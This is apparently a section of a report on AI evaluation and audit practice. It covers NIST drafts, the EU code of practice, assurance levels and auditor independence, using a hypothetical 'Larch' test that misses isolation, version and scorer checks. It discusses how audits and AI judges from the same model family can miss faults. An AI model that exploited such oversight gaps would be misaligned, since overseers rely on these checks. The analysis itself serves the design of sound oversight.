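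NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, is voluntary and covers automated benchmarks. In January 2026 NIST asked readers, among other things, which important practices were missing from the draft. Reviewers tend to do badly on open questions like this, but NIST asked many people with different knowledge and gave them two months to answer.

In Princeton University's reply, a research group reviewed the draft practice by practice. The group found nothing on asking models how confident they are, and argued that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats them as a setting to weigh against cost. It also supported checking the scoring, with evidence from a customer service benchmark where removing tasks with known marking errors improved almost every agent's measured ability to predict its own failures. The group had just published research on reliability, and the gaps it found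 concerned reliability, so security engineers might have found different ones.

A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, is closer to the method in this section. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage way for organisations to build assessments from their own objectives. NIST (2026) accepted comments on the draft until 6 October. Starting from objectives should help a team notice steps missing from a standard test, provided the objectives include protecting outsiders.

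The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets requirements, not just advice, for the companies that sign it. According to the International Network, its Appendix 3 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A scorer that rejects correct answers violates internal validity, and a result from an old version may lack external validity. But a team has to work out for itself the steps that would catch such problems, and none of the three requirements concerns isolation, so a test on machines that are online can still meet all three.

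The code also requires companies to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets companies choose who provides this assurance and how. A board could therefore receive either a conformance check or a specification review, and should ask which one it has.

Confidentiality is a fair objection to publishing everything that these documents recommend. The solutions to Larch's practice networks would help real attackers, and future models might learn them in training. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post in a series by members of the International Network, suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. Where evaluators cannot publish a dataset, they can describe how they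 built and validated it, and perhaps add invented examples. Publishing the three steps missing from the Larch protocol would reveal very little, because the developer could say that it had measured isolation, matched the versions and tested the scorer without disclosing any attacks.

### Who should do the audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor sees and how much they rely on the company's word. The last column below applies the levels to the Larch example.

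| Level | How the auditor works | Rough cost | Which gaps the auditor would probably find |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of testing one system, largely accepting the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 | Perhaps the scorer, if the auditor's own tests give a higher score |
| AAL-2 | Months of work, including interviews, rerunning some internal tests and matching the tested system to the one in use | $1 million or more | The version, and probably the scorer |
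| AAL-3 | Several years of continuous access, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | All three, if the auditor thinks of them |
| AAL-4 | Several separate teams, unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | All three, even if the company tries to hide them, on the same condition |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

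Higher assurance levels remove more reasons to doubt what the company says, but an auditor with complete access can still forget to compare versions. An AAL-1 auditor who starts with a separate list may find gaps that an AAL-3 auditor misses by starting from the company's protocol. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the methods before anyone sees the results, which would make such a list a natural part of the audit at any level.

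The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to give assessors only the minimum information necessary, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access under secure conditions, for example on company premises. They also think auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses access without good reason. The Forum's rule is hard to apply because the company would have to know in advance which information is necessary. In the Larch example, nobody at the company thinks the network settings need examining.

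An internal audit department avoids part of this problem because it works inside the company. Gomez and colleagues describe a department that reports directly to the board and has, in principle, unrestricted access. The department could rehearse the Larch test without sending anything confidential outside. But it is less independent than an outside auditor, and Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit alone independent enough to reassure outsiders.

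Timing is another difficulty. Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days. An annual audit would examine about one release in three. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, which fits between releases but uses up to about half of the interval.

Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists. To find missing steps, an outsider can write the first list, which requires independence but no confidential information, while internal auditors rehearse the run and check the records, which requires access. The outsider should also see the comparison of the lists, since otherwise the company could dismiss the differences without telling anyone.

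Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence more finely. They mark an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, how little technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard the evidence would be to falsify. The lowest mark is the overall grade. Suppose the developer pays an outside firm to audit the Larch test (2 for control). The firm uses another version of Larch to read the transcripts (1 for technology), and the logs are on the developer's own servers (1 for evidence). The overall grade is 1, regardless of the firm's reputation.

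Shared technology matters because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore give the top mark only if the auditor shares no trained component with the system, for example because it uses a fixed program whose results anyone can reproduce.

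They calculate that a typical internal audit, using a second agent from the same model family, would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure needs caution because it mostly restates the assumptions that 90% of such an auditor's misses are shared with the system under audit and that the internal team reports what it finds 60% of the time. Multiplying the remaining 10% by 60% already gives 6%. They also acknowledge that taking the lowest mark makes sense only if a 2 on one scale is comparable to a 2 on another.

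The grades also don't measure whether the auditor listed the needed steps independently of the protocol, which matters most for finding a missing step. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance". An audit could score a perfect 3 on every scale, with an auditor appointed by a regulator, entirely separate technology, and logs that are impossible to forge. It would still miss all three gaps if the auditor worked only from Larch's nine steps. An audit report should therefore include the auditor's own list of needed steps, the date of that list, and the date the auditor first saw the protocol.
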